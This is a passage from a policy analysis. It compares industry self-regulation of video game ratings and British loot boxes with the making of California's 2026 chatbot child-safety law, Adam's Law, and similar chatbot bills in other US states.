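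The surveys also don't test whether the ratings are accurate. Kevin Haninger and Kimberly Thompson of Harvard did so in 2004 by playing 81 games rated T, for ages 13 and over. They found content in 48 percent of the games that could have justified a warning the board had not given. Some of these cases are matters of judgment, but a rater who sees only the publisher's video can miss content that appears after hours of play.

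The surveys also don't show that children were better off. Researchers still disagree about how much harm violent games do, and a parent or older friend could buy the game anyway. The evidence supports the narrower but useful finding that a child in 2011 was much less likely than a child in 2000 to buy an M-rated game alone. The system was meant to do this, because its founders wanted parents to decide.

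### Britain's loot box principles

A loot box may contain a character, a weapon or a footballer for a virtual team, and players often pay with virtual currency that they have bought with real money. After a public call for evidence, the British government concluded in 2022 that people who buy loot boxes are more likely to have gambling problems, but that nobody had established whether one causes the other. Ministers asked the industry to act first and kept legislation as a fallback (Department for Digital, Culture, Media and Sport, *Government response to the call for evidence on loot boxes*, 2022).

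According to DCMS's *Loot boxes in video games*, the department convened a working group that met eight times between September 2022 and June 2023. Members included Electronic Arts, Activision Blizzard King, Take-Two, Apple and Google. Academics and regulators also took part, and a panel of players and parents met three times to comment. Ukie, the industry's trade body, published 11 principles on 18 July 2023 and gave companies a year to adopt them. The government welcomed the principles and said it would not legislate for the time being.

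UKIE's most important loot box principle requires companies to stop anyone under 18 from buying a loot box without a parent's consent or knowledge. Other principles require companies to tell players that a game sells loot boxes before they download it, and to publish the odds of each reward. Inside Global Tech's *UKIE publishes industry principles on paid loot boxes* (2023) notes that the principles do not cover boxes earned only by playing. Only the parental consent rule was new, since advertising rules already required companies to disclose loot boxes, and Apple already required them to publish the odds.

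### What researchers found in the games

Two studies found that companies often ignored loot box rules. *What are the odds?* (Xiao, Henderson and Newall, 2023) examined the 100 highest-earning iPhone games in Britain in mid-2021 and found that 77 sold loot boxes, but only 64 percent of those disclosed any odds. *Beneath the label* (Xiao, 2023) examined a warning label that the ESRB and PEGI, its European counterpart, had introduced for games with loot boxes. On Google's app store, 71 percent of the popular games that should have carried the label did not. The rating system had worked in shops, but it failed on Google's store, which gets its ratings from an automated questionnaire.

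Xiao and Lund (2025), in *Non-compliance with and non-enforcement of UK loot box industry self-regulation*, tested the new principles. They sampled the 100 highest-earning iPhone games in Britain on 18 January 2024 and again on 18 July, the day the principles took effect. A researcher played each game for an hour, gave an age of 17 whenever the game asked, and tried to buy a loot box. Any disclosure counted, however hard it was to find.

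| Among games with loot boxes | January list | July list |
|---|---|---|
| Number of games | 83 | 81 |
| Asked for a parent's consent to a loot box | none | none |
| Disclosed loot boxes on the store page | 9.6% | 23.5% |
| Disclosed odds for at least one loot box | 59.0% | 63.0% |
| Disclosed odds for every loot box found | 13.3% | 8.6% |

A few games blocked players who truthfully gave their age as 17. Counting these games as compliant raises the July figure for parental consent to 12.5 percent, but most of them let a blocked player enter an age again. Even the companies that disclosed their loot boxes on the store page put the notice where customers had to tap "more" to see it.

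Some of the companies that broke the loot box rules had sat on the working group that designed them. Activision Blizzard King did not mention loot boxes on the store page for Call of Duty: Mobile, and Electronic Arts left out the odds for some boxes in Golf Clash.

In June 2024 Xiao sent Ukie and the government a list of the games from January that broke the disclosure rules, with evidence, and asked for action. After the deadline, 11 of the 72 games that had not mentioned loot boxes on their store pages did so. None of the 70 that had failed to publish all their odds had corrected this. Apple removed none of the games. Ukie had threatened offenders with fines and removal from app stores, but it could impose neither and depended on app stores and rating bodies to act. Nobody had the power to enforce the parental consent rule. Academics had advised Ukie and the department to set up a proper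 enforcement system, but neither had done so.

### Ukie's objections

Ukie rejected the study in May 2025. According to mobilegamer.biz, Ukie objected that the study had a narrow sample, covered a single platform, ignored Apple's parental controls and lacked peer review. The last objection is wrong, because Peer Community in Registered Reports (2025), a peer-review service, approved the finished paper after a round of review.

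Ukie's point about parental controls is stronger. Apple's "Ask to Buy" feature sends a child's purchase to a parent for approval, so families that use it are better protected than a score of zero suggests. But the parent is usually asked to approve a purchase of virtual currency, and gets no second request when the child spends it on a loot box. The feature also predates the principles, so if it were enough, no new rule would have been needed.

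Sampling only one platform is a real limitation, though earlier scrutiny probably made the leading games look better than the rest. In the July sample, 19 of the 68 previously studied games disclosed their loot boxes on the store page, and none of the 13 new ones did. Xiao also campaigns for stricter law and has filed complaints against game companies. He and Lund set their 80 percent pass mark in advance and invited Ukie and the department to say what results they would consider acceptable, but both declined.

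### What the government did next

The government had commissioned its own evaluation in 2024 from PUBLIC, a consultancy, with the University of York. Xiao was a paid consultant on it, so it is not fully independent of his work. The researchers surveyed 2,331 parents and 2,493 children, interviewed or observed 20 people at home, and analysed 20 games, according to PUBLIC's *Lootboxes* (2026). Ministers received the report in December 2025, and the department published it on 4 December 2026, almost two and a half years after the principles took effect.

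The department announced that 45 percent of children had spent money on loot boxes. Indie Tooling's *UK tells games industry to tighten loot box protections for kids* (2026) explains that the question also covered other random rewards and virtual currency, which children can spend on other things, and that the schools were a convenience sample. The Gambling Commission's figure of 22 percent, for loot boxes alone, is probably more accurate. The findings about the games are harder to dispute. Of eight mobile games with paid loot boxes, only two gave odds for every box, and five offered no way to request a refund within the game.

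The government responded with a four-point plan for better age checks, more awareness of risk, clearer information, and monitoring and reporting (DCMS, *Government steps up industry pressure on loot box protections*, 2026). Ukie will lead the work. *UK Loot Box Plan* (Tupikova, 2026) reports that the industry's plan is due in late January 2027 and that ministers will consider legislation if progress lags. Since June 2026 PEGI has given a 16 rating to newly submitted games with paid random items, and in October it began to re-rate older downloads. The European Commission went further in November 2026 and proposed banning the sale of loot boxes to under-18s, but the European Parliament and member states have yet to agree (Petrov, *EU Digital Fairness Act and Games*, 2026).

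### Why the results differed

The American senators' bill set a deadline and named the body that would take over if the industry missed it. British ministers said they might legislate, then said they would not yet, and never named a level of compliance that would change their minds. A law does not guarantee better results. Belgium applied its gambling law to loot boxes in 2018, but in mid-2022 Xiao still found them in 82 of the 100 highest-earning iPhone games there. South Korea did better by making disclosure of odds a legal duty and enforcing it. Electronic Arts, which had given the chance of some rewards as "less than 1%", published a figure of 0.045% there.

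Outsiders measured compliance in both cases, but the FTC was a government agency that repeated its checks and published results for named chains. Xiao and Lund also named games, but had no power over the companies. Their work had the most effect when a regulator took it up. Hutch Games disclosed the loot boxes in its racing game F1 Clash after the Advertising Standards Authority upheld Xiao's complaint.

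Obeying the rules also cost some companies more than others. A shop that refuses to sell a 15-year-old an M-rated game can sell them another game at the same price, or sell the M-rated one to a parent. A company with a free mobile game has no such substitute for a lost loot box sale. In an invented example, a game that earned £10 million a year, 15 percent of it from children, would lose £750,000 a year if parents refused half of those purchases. But cost can't explain why three-quarters of the games did not mention loot boxes on their store pages, because adding a sentence takes a few minutes. Some companies may have feared losing downloads, and others may have known that nobody would punish them.

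Shops were also easier to check. A clerk either sells the game or refuses, and a 14-year-old can test that in minutes. Xiao and Lund needed an hour to check each game, sometimes missed loot boxes, and had to apply a definition so broad that it covered a Minecraft world in which defeated enemies drop random rewards. A clerk can also see that a customer looks 14. Of the 100 games on the July list, 39 asked the player's age, and all 39 accepted any answer.

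## California's chatbot law, 2025 to 2026

Governor Newsom signed California's chatbot law, Senate Bill (SB) 1119 or Adam's Law, on 10 September 2026. From 2027 it requires chatbot companies either to determine their users' ages or to give all users the protections meant for children. The law bars them from asking for a user's age and accepting any answer, as game companies in Britain routinely did. It followed a weaker law, a veto and a ballot measure that OpenAI helped to write, and legislators amended it heavily three days before the final vote.

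The deaths of several teenagers prompted the legislation. Adam Raine died in April 2025 at 16, and Sewell Setzer III, from Florida, died at 14. Raine's family sued OpenAI, and Setzer's sued Character.AI, which lets users design chatbots with their own personalities. Both families alleged that a chatbot had contributed to their son's death. Roughly half of teenagers say they use companion chatbots, and 11 percent use them daily, according to *Companion chatbots* (2026), the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's analysis of SB 1119.

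### One bill signed and one vetoed

Newsom signed California's first chatbot law on 13 October 2025. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 243* (2025), written by Senator Steve Padilla, required companies to tell users that a chatbot is not human if a reasonable person might be misled, and to have a protocol for users who express suicidal thoughts. The rules for minors used a weak standard, because they applied only if a company actually knew that a user was a minor. The company then had to take reasonable measures against sexually explicit images and remind the user every three hours to take a break. Anyone injured by a violation could sue for actual damages or $1,000 per violation, whichever was greater.

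Early versions of SB 243 also required an outside audit. TechNet, a trade group for technology companies, told the Assembly committee that legislators had removed the audit "following industry engagement" about its cost and the risk of disclosing trade secrets. TechNet had an interest in presenting the removal as a settled compromise because it was opposing an audit in the new bill. Still, its account of how industry weakened a child-safety law is unusually direct.

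Assembly Bill (AB) 1064, by Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, was stricter. According to Axios' *California's next AI chatbots fight* (2025), the original bill would have banned "emotionally manipulative" chatbots for children, made developers classify their systems by risk, and required a parent's written consent before a company trained a model on a child's personal information. Legislators narrowed it. According to the Office of Senate Floor Analyses' *Leading Ethical AI Development (LEAD) for Kids Act* (2025), the final version prohibited companies from offering companion chatbots to children unless the chatbots met certain conditions, mainly that they not be foreseeably capable of harmful behaviour such as encouraging self-harm or violence. The Assembly had passed an earlier version 59 to 12.

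Newsom vetoed AB 1064 hours after signing SB 243, Newsday reported. He wrote that the vetoed bill could lead to "a total ban on the use of these products by minors", and promised to work on another bill in 2026. Child advocates had argued that AB 1064 would protect children better than SB 243, according to the Californian news organisation CalMatters (2025). The bill's sponsor, Common Sense Media, blamed the veto on a "multimillion-dollar pressure campaign" in *Big Tech Lobby Kills Critical Kids’ AI Safety Legislation* (2025).

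Newsom's objection was reasonable, whether or not the lobbying also influenced him. A developer can make harmful replies rare, but it can hardly promise that a general-purpose chatbot is incapable of producing one, so a cautious company might well have barred minors from using its chatbot.

### OpenAI's position on state laws

In August 2025 OpenAI asked California to treat a developer of advanced models as compliant with state law if it had signed the European Union's code of practice or a safety agreement with a US federal agency. The request came in *Recognition of International and Federal AI Safety Frameworks for State Law Compliance* (Lehane, 2025), a letter to Newsom from the company's chief global affairs officer. The letter also asked the state to exempt smaller developers from duties that large companies could bear more easily. It concerned the safety of the most powerful models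 and did not mention children.

Forlini reports that Lehane publicly supported a national approach while Congress was considering a moratorium on state AI laws, and that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, personally gave tens of millions of dollars to Leading the Future, a political fund that opposed state AI laws. A year later OpenAI was helping to write a state AI law. When Adam's Law reached Newsom's desk, Ann O'Leary, a vice president at OpenAI, wrote that it would "set the standard for AI youth safety moving forward".

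The change was only partial. Lehane's 2025 letter had also asked California to create a model for other states to follow, and both positions would have spared OpenAI from complying with many different laws. Philip Morris made a similar calculation about federal regulation. No comparable internal papers from OpenAI are public, so its reasons can only be inferred. Public anger over Raine's death and the prospect of losing a vote on a stricter measure may have mattered as much as avoiding many different laws.

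### The ballot measure and its coalition

Californians can bypass the Legislature by collecting enough signatures to put a proposed law to the voters. After the veto, Common Sense Media proposed a ballot measure on children and AI, and OpenAI proposed a rival one. On 9 January 2026 they merged the two as the Parents and Kids Safe AI Act, which made them co-authors in the strict sense. Common Sense Media had spent the previous autumn condemning the technology industry's lobbying.

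Common Sense Media no longer had to fight a richly funded opponent, and OpenAI no longer faced a measure written entirely by its critics. Yandle pointed out that bootleggers and Baptists can support the same law without ever meeting, but Common Sense Media and OpenAI wrote their measure together.

A ballot measure would also have been hard to change, because California's constitution bars legislators from amending a law that voters have passed unless the measure allows it or voters approve the amendment. *SB 1119 (Padilla) Companion Chatbots* (2026), a letter from a business coalition led by the California Chamber of Commerce, also objects that the ballot proposals would have limited the Legislature's role. A company that had obtained favourable wording would have seen the same limit as an advantage, much as tobacco companies valued preemption.

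OpenAI also funded the Parents and Kids Safe AI Coalition, which recruited child-safety organisations to support the effort. The San Francisco Standard reported that some of these partners said they had not known OpenAI was paying for it. The company's support for the ballot measure was public, so the arrangement was less hidden than the shopkeepers' campaigns that Philip Morris scripted in Ohio. But front groups gain credibility in the same way, from partners who lend their names without knowing who funds the group.

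On 18 March a coalition of child-safety advocates, civil society groups and technology policy organisations published an open letter titled "Oppose OpenAI Writing Its Own Regulations in California". Critics said the measure gave families no right to sue. Children Now, a Californian advocacy group, later wrote that it contained "numerous loopholes" and serious limits on enforcement. Common Sense Media and OpenAI put the measure on hold. The Assembly committee observed that supporters and opponents of the new bill agreed that the Legislature was a far better place to settle the question.

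### The bill and its critics

The abandoned measure still influenced the law. According to the committee, Padilla's SB 1119 and a parallel bill by Bauer-Kahan and Assemblymember Buffy Wicks set out to build on its framework. Like the measure, both bills covered age assurance, risk assessments, content limits, privacy, audits and enforcement. The Senate passed SB 1119 by a vote of 39 to 0.

Some child advocates wanted a stricter bill. The Senate Judiciary Committee's April analysis, *Companion chatbots* (2026), listed the Children's Advocacy Institute at the University of San Diego among the bill's opponents. By July the institute was offering to support the bill if legislators clearly prohibited chatbots from simulating intimacy, affection or friendship with children. A teachers' union made a similar request. Common Sense Media, Mothers Against Media Addiction and the Los Angeles school district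 backed the bill.

The trade associations opposed the bill unless legislators amended it, although in April their letter called it "an important step in the right direction". They made several objections:

- "Severe psychological harm to a reasonable child" is hard to interpret, because children of different ages react so differently.
- Yearly risk assessments are impractical, and publishing internal analyses would discourage candour.
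- Prosecutors could win punitive damages, which punish a company beyond the harm it caused, without showing any harm.
- Each missed reminder would count as a separate violation.

TechNet added that a two-hour daily limit might suit an app sold as a companion but not a general assistant that a 17-year-old uses for schoolwork. This is a fair point, because the law's definition of a companion chatbot probably covers some general assistants. It is also one of the few objections that concerned children's experience rather than companies' costs.

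### Four texts compared

The table follows the main provisions from the vetoed bill to the enacted law. The last two columns rely on the committee's July analysis and the text of the law, which CalMatters (2026) publishes with earlier versions of the bill.

| | AB 1064 (vetoed) | Ballot measure | SB 1119, 1 July | Adam's Law |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scope and exemptions | Companion chatbots offered to under-18s, unless not foreseeably capable of listed harms | Chatbots that under-18s use | Companion chatbots; exempts customer service, some game characters, voice speakers, and chatbots that colleges or employers provide | The same, but companies that bar under-18s escape most duties |
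| Age assurance | Ban covered users under 18 | Required | Age signal from the user's device, or child protections for everyone | The same, with a "reasonable determination" of age if there is no signal |
| Memory and time limits | None | Parental controls | Memory off and chats deleted within 48 hours unless a parent agrees; one hour per conversation, two hours a day | Memory off by default, with an exception at 16 and 17; one hour per session, two hours a day; only a parent can change the settings |
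| Audits | None | Independent audits | Every year, under the Attorney General's rules | Every two years, starting by 2029; smaller companies exempt until 2032 |
| Who may sue, and for what | Attorney General; harmed children and their parents, including for punitive damages | No right for families, according to critics | Public prosecutors, and harmed children and their parents; both could seek punitive damages | Public prosecutors for penalties; harmed children and their parents for actual damages |

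The enacted law does much more than the ballot measure on lawsuits and time limits. It also removes the knowledge standard that weakened SB 243. A company can no longer avoid its duties by not asking users' ages, because if it doesn't ask, it must apply the child protections to every user, including adults. *Adam's Law* (Eichen and Leong, 2026), written by two lawyers, contrasts this with many other states' chatbot laws, whose protections begin only when a company knows or has reason to know that a user is a minor.

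The default limits are strict too. A teenager whose account is not linked to a parent's cannot change them. The limit covers all the chatbots one company controls, but a teenager who reaches it could still move to another company's.

AB 1064 would have kept dangerous chatbots away from children altogether, whereas Adam's Law allows children to use them but regulates how the chatbots behave and how long children can spend on them. AB 1064 would probably have protected children better if companies had responded by making safer products for them. If companies had instead barred children but checked ages badly, some children would have used adult versions with no child protections.

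### The negotiations

An OpenAI spokesperson told Forlini that Anthropic, Google, Meta and Amazon were "equally involved" in the talks and that each company had its own main points. A person familiar with the talks said they became heated at times but could not disclose the points in dispute. Except for Anthropic's exemption, no public evidence links a particular company to a particular clause.

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, also tried to speak to Newsom in the last week of August, according to a Politico report summarised in Gizmodo's *Sam Altman Tried to Lobby Gavin Newsom*. A person familiar with the matter denied that the two men spoke directly that week. Legislators amended the bill on Friday 28 August and passed it on Monday 31 August. California requires a bill to be public in its final form for 72 hours before a vote, so the amendments came almost as late as they could, and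 people outside the negotiations had a weekend to read them.

The amendments loosened the bill's limits on memory for 16- and 17-year-olds. OpenAI's letter supporting the bill, *Senate Bill 1119 (Padilla, Wicks, Bauer-Kahan)* (2026), has the same date as the amendments. In it, OpenAI praised legislators for preserving "responsible uses of memory" and called memory integral to the teenage version of ChatGPT, which it had launched ten days earlier. The timing suggests OpenAI knew what the final text would contain and liked it, but doesn't show that OpenAI wrote the change.

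### What changed on 28 August

SB 1119 had already changed since the July hearing. Legislators had replaced yearly risk assessments with assessments before each new or substantially modified chatbot, moved audits to every two years, and added a general duty of care. The amendments of 28 August then made these changes:

| Subject | Before 28 August | As enacted |
|---|---|---|
| Duty of care | Ensure that the chatbot poses no unreasonable risk of listed harms to a minor | Removed |
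| Lawsuits by families | Over any violation that causes a listed harm | Only over the crisis protocol, safeguards, default settings, AI notices and banned behaviour |
| Damages for families | Actual and punitive | Actual; emotional harm must be serious distress, and financial harm must exceed $1,000 |
| Signs of suicide risk | Notify a linked parent within 12 hours | If the threat is credible and imminent, notify a linked parent or connect the child to a crisis line |
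| Death or serious self-harm linked to the chatbot | Notify a parent, local authorities and the Attorney General within 12 hours | Notify a parent as soon as practicable |
| Memory | Off by default for all under-18s | May be on by default at 16 and 17 with safeguards |
| First audit | By July 2027 | By January 2029 |
| Audit report | The Attorney General receives the full report, and the company publishes a redacted copy | The company submits and publishes summaries; the Attorney General can obtain the report "for cause" |
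| Outside researchers | May request audit data | Removed |

The same amendments gave the bill the name Adam's Law.

Most of these changes weakened enforcement more than they weakened the rules. The one-hour and two-hour limits survived, along with the ban on simulating romance with a child and the restrictions on targeted advertising. But a family cannot sue under the law over a missing age check or the sale of a child's data, and only a prosecutor can act on those violations.

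Legislators also removed a clause that counted each prohibited reply as a separate violation. Under the earlier text, a company that negligently sent one child 20 prohibited replies could have faced up to $100,000 in penalties, or $5,000 per reply. The final text keeps the $5,000 maximum but does not define how to count violations, so a court might treat all 20 as one.

The loss of punitive damages has a limited effect because Adam's Law leaves other legal remedies in place. A family can still bring a wrongful death case under ordinary law and seek punitive damages there. The 1965 law on cigarette warnings, by contrast, gave manufacturers a defence against some lawsuits. The duty of care is a greater loss because it would have covered dangers that legislators had not thought to list.

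When a company detects a threat of self-harm, the law lets it choose between notifying a parent and giving the child a direct connection to a crisis line. Lecher (2026), in *California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from ‘addictive’ social media*, reported instead that the company must alert parents. The company must notify a parent, if practicable, once it knows that a child has died or seriously harmed themselves because of the conversations.

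Some of the late changes were improvements. The earlier text required companies to keep every conversation with a child for as long as the chatbot was in use and for ten years after that, which would have created a large store of private material. The enacted version requires them to keep only records that indicate serious self-harm or a risk of it, for at least three years. It also excuses a company from notifying a parent if that would put the child at risk of serious harm.

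Legislators did, however, move away from one request by child advocates, a clear ban on simulated affection and friendship. The mid-August text prohibited a chatbot from expressing emotional attachment to a child, but the final text does not. It still bans expressing romantic interest, claiming a special relationship with the child and encouraging the child to rely on the chatbot for emotional support. A chatbot that tells a 12-year-old that it missed them might break one of those rules, but the violation is no longer clear.

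### The exemption for companies that bar children

Forlini reported that Anthropic had negotiated its way out of the law because it does not admit users under 18. The statute largely confirms this. It does not name Anthropic, but a clause added on 28 August applies most of the duties only to operators who allow child users "once age has been determined". A company that excludes minors must still determine its users' ages and publish a description of how it does so, and prosecutors can enforce both duties.

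Anthropic probably cannot rely on an age limit in its terms of service. The Attorney General's proposed rules on age assurance reject both such limits and self-declared ages, according to Eichen and Leong. If Anthropic did not check ages, it would have to apply the child protections to everyone, and adults would face a two-hour daily limit. Anthropic therefore has a strong commercial reason to check ages properly, at least for its Californian users.

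The amendment also changed less than Forlini's account implies. Even before 28 August, the crisis protocol, default limits and parental controls applied only to companies that admit children. The new clause mainly exempted companies such as Anthropic from risk assessments and audits. A good argument for this is that a product no child uses does not need a child-safety assessment.

The weakness is that nobody independent will routinely test whether the product has child users. An auditor could check an age system with test accounts, much as the FTC sent teenagers into shops, but the law does not require this of companies that bar children, so a prosecutor would have to discover any child users without an audit.

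If a child got past the check, the family could not sue under Adam's Law, because the duties that allow lawsuits would not apply to the company. The company would still need a suicide protocol under SB 243, which covers users of all ages on this point and lets injured people sue. Any company that bars minors can use the exemption. Character.AI, which announced a ban on under-18s after several lawsuits, would probably qualify if its age checks meet the standard.

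### Stronger than expected, or weakened at the end

There is a good case that the companies accepted far more than they originally wanted. In 2025 the industry got the audit removed from SB 243, but the 2026 bill brought it back, along with time limits, advertising rules and age checks that cannot rely on a user's word. OpenAI had asked California to defer to other governments' frameworks, but ended up supporting a state law with its own duties. The trade associations still opposed the bill in July. In the California Senate's *A Victory for Children*, the legislators who wrote the bill called it the country's most comprehensive set of protections for children using chatbots. Legislators tend to praise their own bills, but the text gives them some basis for the claim.

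The companies did not have to change much to accept some of these duties. According to OpenAI's letter, ChatGPT already had parental controls, notifications for high-risk situations and rules against romantic conversations with minors, so a law requiring them places little burden on the market leader. The letter also describes quiet hours, study hours and break reminders but does not mention a one-hour session limit or a two-hour daily limit, so the default limits may well go further than OpenAI's own product did.

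The case that legislators weakened the law at the end is also strong. The trade associations won on punitive damages, yearly assessments and the counting of violations. They did not remove psychological harm from the definition of harm, the ban on chatbots diagnosing or treating children, or the audits, though the audits will start later and reveal less. Outsiders also lost the means to measure compliance. Researchers cannot request audit data, the public will see only summaries, and companies no longer have to publish summaries of incidents from their own reporting systems. In the American video game case, published results for named shops gave the industry a reason to improve. Under Adam's Law, the Attorney General can use a full audit report in enforcement, but the report stays confidential.

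Which reading is right depends largely on what would have happened to the stricter mid-August text. The Legislature might well have passed it. The Senate had unanimously approved a version with punitive damages, and in 2025 both chambers had passed AB 1064 over industry opposition. Newsom's approval was less certain, but his record does not show that he would have vetoed the text. He had objected to AB 1064 because it might ban children from chatbots, not because it allowed lawsuits, and he had signed SB 243, which included a private right of action and minimum damages of $1,000.

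On the other hand, a veto would have left children with SB 243 alone for at least another year, and Newsom's successor, who takes office in January 2027, might have been less willing to sign. If legislators believed there was a substantial risk of a veto, accepting weaker enforcement was defensible. The evidence suggests that the companies gained valuable concessions in the final days, but that children in California will have more protection than they would have without the law.

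### The cost to start-ups

The American Innovators Network, which represents start-ups and developers, told the committee that yearly risk assessments and independent audits would place disproportionate costs on small companies. Fixed costs generally take up a larger share of a small company's revenue.

Legislators responded by exempting companies with less than $500 million in annual revenue from audits until 2032. They also let a company cover a group of similar chatbots with one risk assessment, and reuse an assessment or audit done for another law if its scope is similar. Only large companies will therefore pay for audits during the first three years, which is the opposite of what Salop and Scheffman's theory predicts for a rule that incumbents helped to write.

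The exemption weakens protection for children. The committee listed Replika and Nomi among apps marketed for friendship, romance or therapy. Most such apps probably earn far less than $500 million a year, yet they are the products most likely to foster the emotional dependence that the law is meant to prevent. Their makers must still assess risks and follow the rules on behaviour, but no independent auditor will check their compliance until 2032.

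Smaller companies can also avoid the costs by barring minors. Suppose a start-up earns $200,000 a year from teenage users and would spend $500,000 a year on crisis protocols, parental controls and testing. Excluding them would save it $300,000 a year, before the cost of age checks. A company earning $200 million a year from teenagers would keep them. If many small companies barred minors, teenagers would be left with a few large providers. Those providers would face less competition for young users, who may keep using the same assistant into adulthood. This outcome is speculative, since the figures are invented and the law is not yet in force, but it would entrench incumbents without any clause that openly favours them.

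### What takes effect and when

The law starts on 1 January 2027, but most of its duties begin later:

| Date | What begins |
|---|---|
| 1 January 2027 | Companies must determine users' ages or protect all users as children |
| 1 July 2027 | Risk assessments, crisis protocols, default limits, and rules on advertising and data |
| By 1 January 2028 | First tests of safety features with children and parents; a complaints system run by the Attorney General |
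| By 1 January 2029 | First audits of companies with revenue of $500 million or more |
| 1 January 2032 | Exemption from audits ends for smaller companies |

This timetable seems to leave a gap. Adam's Law repeals SB 243's rules for known minors with no delayed date, but the replacement rules do not begin until July 2027. For the first half of that year, neither law would specifically require companies to give minors break reminders or to keep sexually explicit images from them. Most companies will probably keep these features, and other laws still cover the worst material. The gap looks like a drafting oversight, and legislators could close it with a short bill.

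The audit rules also depend on AB 1405, a separate bill on AI auditors. The statute contains two versions of the audit section, one with requirements for auditors' independence and competence and one without them. The version without them applies if AB 1405 takes effect by the start of 2027. *California Leads the Way With New Slate of AI Bills* (Tobey, Carr and Atleson, 2026) reported that Newsom had signed bills on independent audits by mid-September. Both versions have the same late start for audits.

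The most important rules still to come cover how companies determine a user's age. An app will rely mainly on an age signal from the user's phone or computer, but a chatbot in a web browser may receive no signal. The company must then make a reasonable determination of age under California's 2024 social media law. The Attorney General proposed rules for this in May 2026 and was due to complete them by the end of the year. According to Eichen and Leong, the proposals would allow companies to estimate age from a face, check government identification, or use cryptographic methods that confirm whether someone is a minor without revealing anything else. Lenient final rules would weaken both the child protections and the exemption for adult-only companies, because both depend on identifying children correctly.

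The Attorney General will have less power over the rest of the law, because the amendments of 28 August removed a clause that allowed the office to adopt any regulations reasonably necessary to carry out the law. Courts will therefore have to decide, case by case, what counts as flattery "disproportionate to the context" or as a reasonable measure to prevent it.

The content rules may also face a constitutional challenge. The Supreme Court struck down California's law on violent video games because games are a form of speech, and companies could argue that a chatbot's replies are speech too. The committee's staff answered that no person chooses the words a chatbot generates. In the case over Setzer's death, a judge in Florida rejected Character.AI's free-speech defence and let the lawsuit proceed, but the parties settled, so the question remains open for other courts. If a court struck down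 some of the content rules, the law's severability clause would keep the remaining provisions in force.

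## Chatbot and age-check bills in other US states and Congress

While California negotiated Adam's Law, other states passed chatbot laws that mostly require less of companies. By September 2026, twelve states, including California, had chatbot laws, according to *What 12 State 'Companion Bot' Laws Demand of AI Providers* (Tobey, Carr and Atleson, 2026). The laws in New York, California and Hawaii were already in force, and the other nine take effect in 2027. Five of the twelve began as very similar bills, and Google publicly supported at least two of them.

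### Six bills with similar wording

Oregon passed its chatbot law, SB 1546, in March 2026. Transformer identified six bills in other states that copied the law's structure but added limits on companies' duties and liability, and five of them became law.

| Bill | Google's reported position | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Arizona HB 2311 | Supported | Passed the House, but was not law by September |
| Colorado HB 1263 | None reported | Signed 29 May |
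| Georgia SB 540 | None reported | Law, effective 2027 |
| Hawaii SB 3001 | Supported, with amendments | Signed 14 July |
| Idaho SB 1297 | None reported | Law, effective 2027 |
| Nebraska LB 1185 | Supported | Became part of another law, signed 14 April |

In March the Nebraska bill looked likely to die in committee. The Legislature then added its text to a bill on the ownership of farm data, *Legislative Bill 525* (2026), which the governor signed a few weeks later.

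The bills plainly share a source, though their similar wording can't show who wrote it. Nebraska's law and a House draft of Hawaii's bill exempt the same seven kinds of software in nearly the same words. The bill the Colorado General Assembly first considered also used Nebraska's definition of a chatbot, a system that "primarily simulates human conversation and interaction".

Marjorie Connolly of the Tech Oversight Project, which campaigns against the largest technology companies, told Transformer that lobbyists supply full bill text and use proxy groups to suggest local support. Koustubh Bagchi of Chamber of Progress, a trade group whose members include Google and OpenAI, said he had not seen a model bill. He added that Google had been consistent about what it wanted when discussing provisions with legislators. Google and the bills' sponsors did not answer Transformer's questions about who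 had shaped the text.

Testimony is firmer evidence, but of support for a bill, not of who wrote it. At the Nebraska hearing on 9 February, a Google representative, two business groups and a clinical psychologist were among those who spoke for the bill. The Nebraska Legislature's record (2026) lists no opponents. According to the Legislature's *AI safety regulations considered*, the director of Tech Nebraska, an industry association, praised the bill for not letting individuals sue and for not making AI developers automatically liable for what other companies build with their models.

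The privacy organisation EPIC's *People-First Chatbot Bill* (2026) offered legislators an alternative to the text circulated by industry, with the backing of consumer and child-safety groups in several states. Like the Kids Code coalition, EPIC would not be bound by the rules it proposed.

### What Google asked for in Hawaii

Hawaii's public records show the exact changes Google requested. Google's representative testified in support of the bill in February, March and April 2026, and attached proposed amendments each time. That makes Google, in the strict sense, a co-author of at least part of the text, whoever wrote the first draft.

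The February list is among the statements published with the Hawaii Department of Commerce and Consumer Affairs' *Testimony of the Department of Commerce and Consumer Affairs* (2026). Google wanted to delete a duty to prevent suicidal content, which it called duplicative and technically infeasible, and a clause that it thought would let individuals sue. Two Senate committees then amended the bill, and the Hawaii Senate's *Stand. Com. Rep. No. 2388* (2026) lists their changes. They removed the duty "as duplicative", lengthened the interval between reminders from one hour to three, as Google had asked, and delayed the bill's effective date. They kept the clause on lawsuits and strengthened it by making any violation an unfair or deceptive business practice.

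State officials prompted some of the other changes. The attorney general's office advised deleting a ban on statements that simulate emotional dependence or romance, because the terms were vague and the ban might violate the right to free speech. The committees deleted it. Google had praised the bill for restricting romantic personas, though a reader who compared only the first and second drafts might have blamed the company for the deletion.

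The bill then became stricter in the House. Mick Tobin of the Young People's Alliance, an advocacy group led by young people, told legislators that his group had secured limits on manipulative design, which it took from a rival Hawaii bill and from Washington's new law. The committee also removed the seven exemptions. But it barred private lawsuits, according to a resident's testimony published with the Hawaii Department of the Attorney General's *Testimony of the Department of the Attorney General* (2026). On 1 April Google asked the next committee to restore the exemptions and delete the passage that contained the new limits. The final text, the Hawaii Legislature's *Relating to Artificial Intelligence* (2026), gave Google some of what it wanted:

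| Google's request | Final law |
|---|---|
| Reminders every three hours instead of every hour | Hourly reminders for known minors, unless a disclaimer stays on screen |
| No private lawsuits | Bars them |
| No duties to people without an account | Covers only users with an account |
| Exempt chatbots built into other products | No such exemption, but a narrow definition of "AI companion" |
| Delete the limits on fostering emotional dependency | Omits them, but bars chatbots from discouraging users from leaving |
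| A year to prepare | In force on signature |

The definition of an AI companion may have helped Google more than the exemption it lost would have. It covers only chatbots that remember earlier conversations, ask unprompted questions about emotions and sustain a dialogue about personal matters. New York's law uses the same three tests. Replika, an app sold as a friend, clearly meets them. ChatGPT, which Adam Raine was using, and Google's Gemini remember earlier conversations and discuss personal matters, but they mostly answer questions rather than raise feelings unprompted, so they may well fall outside the definition.

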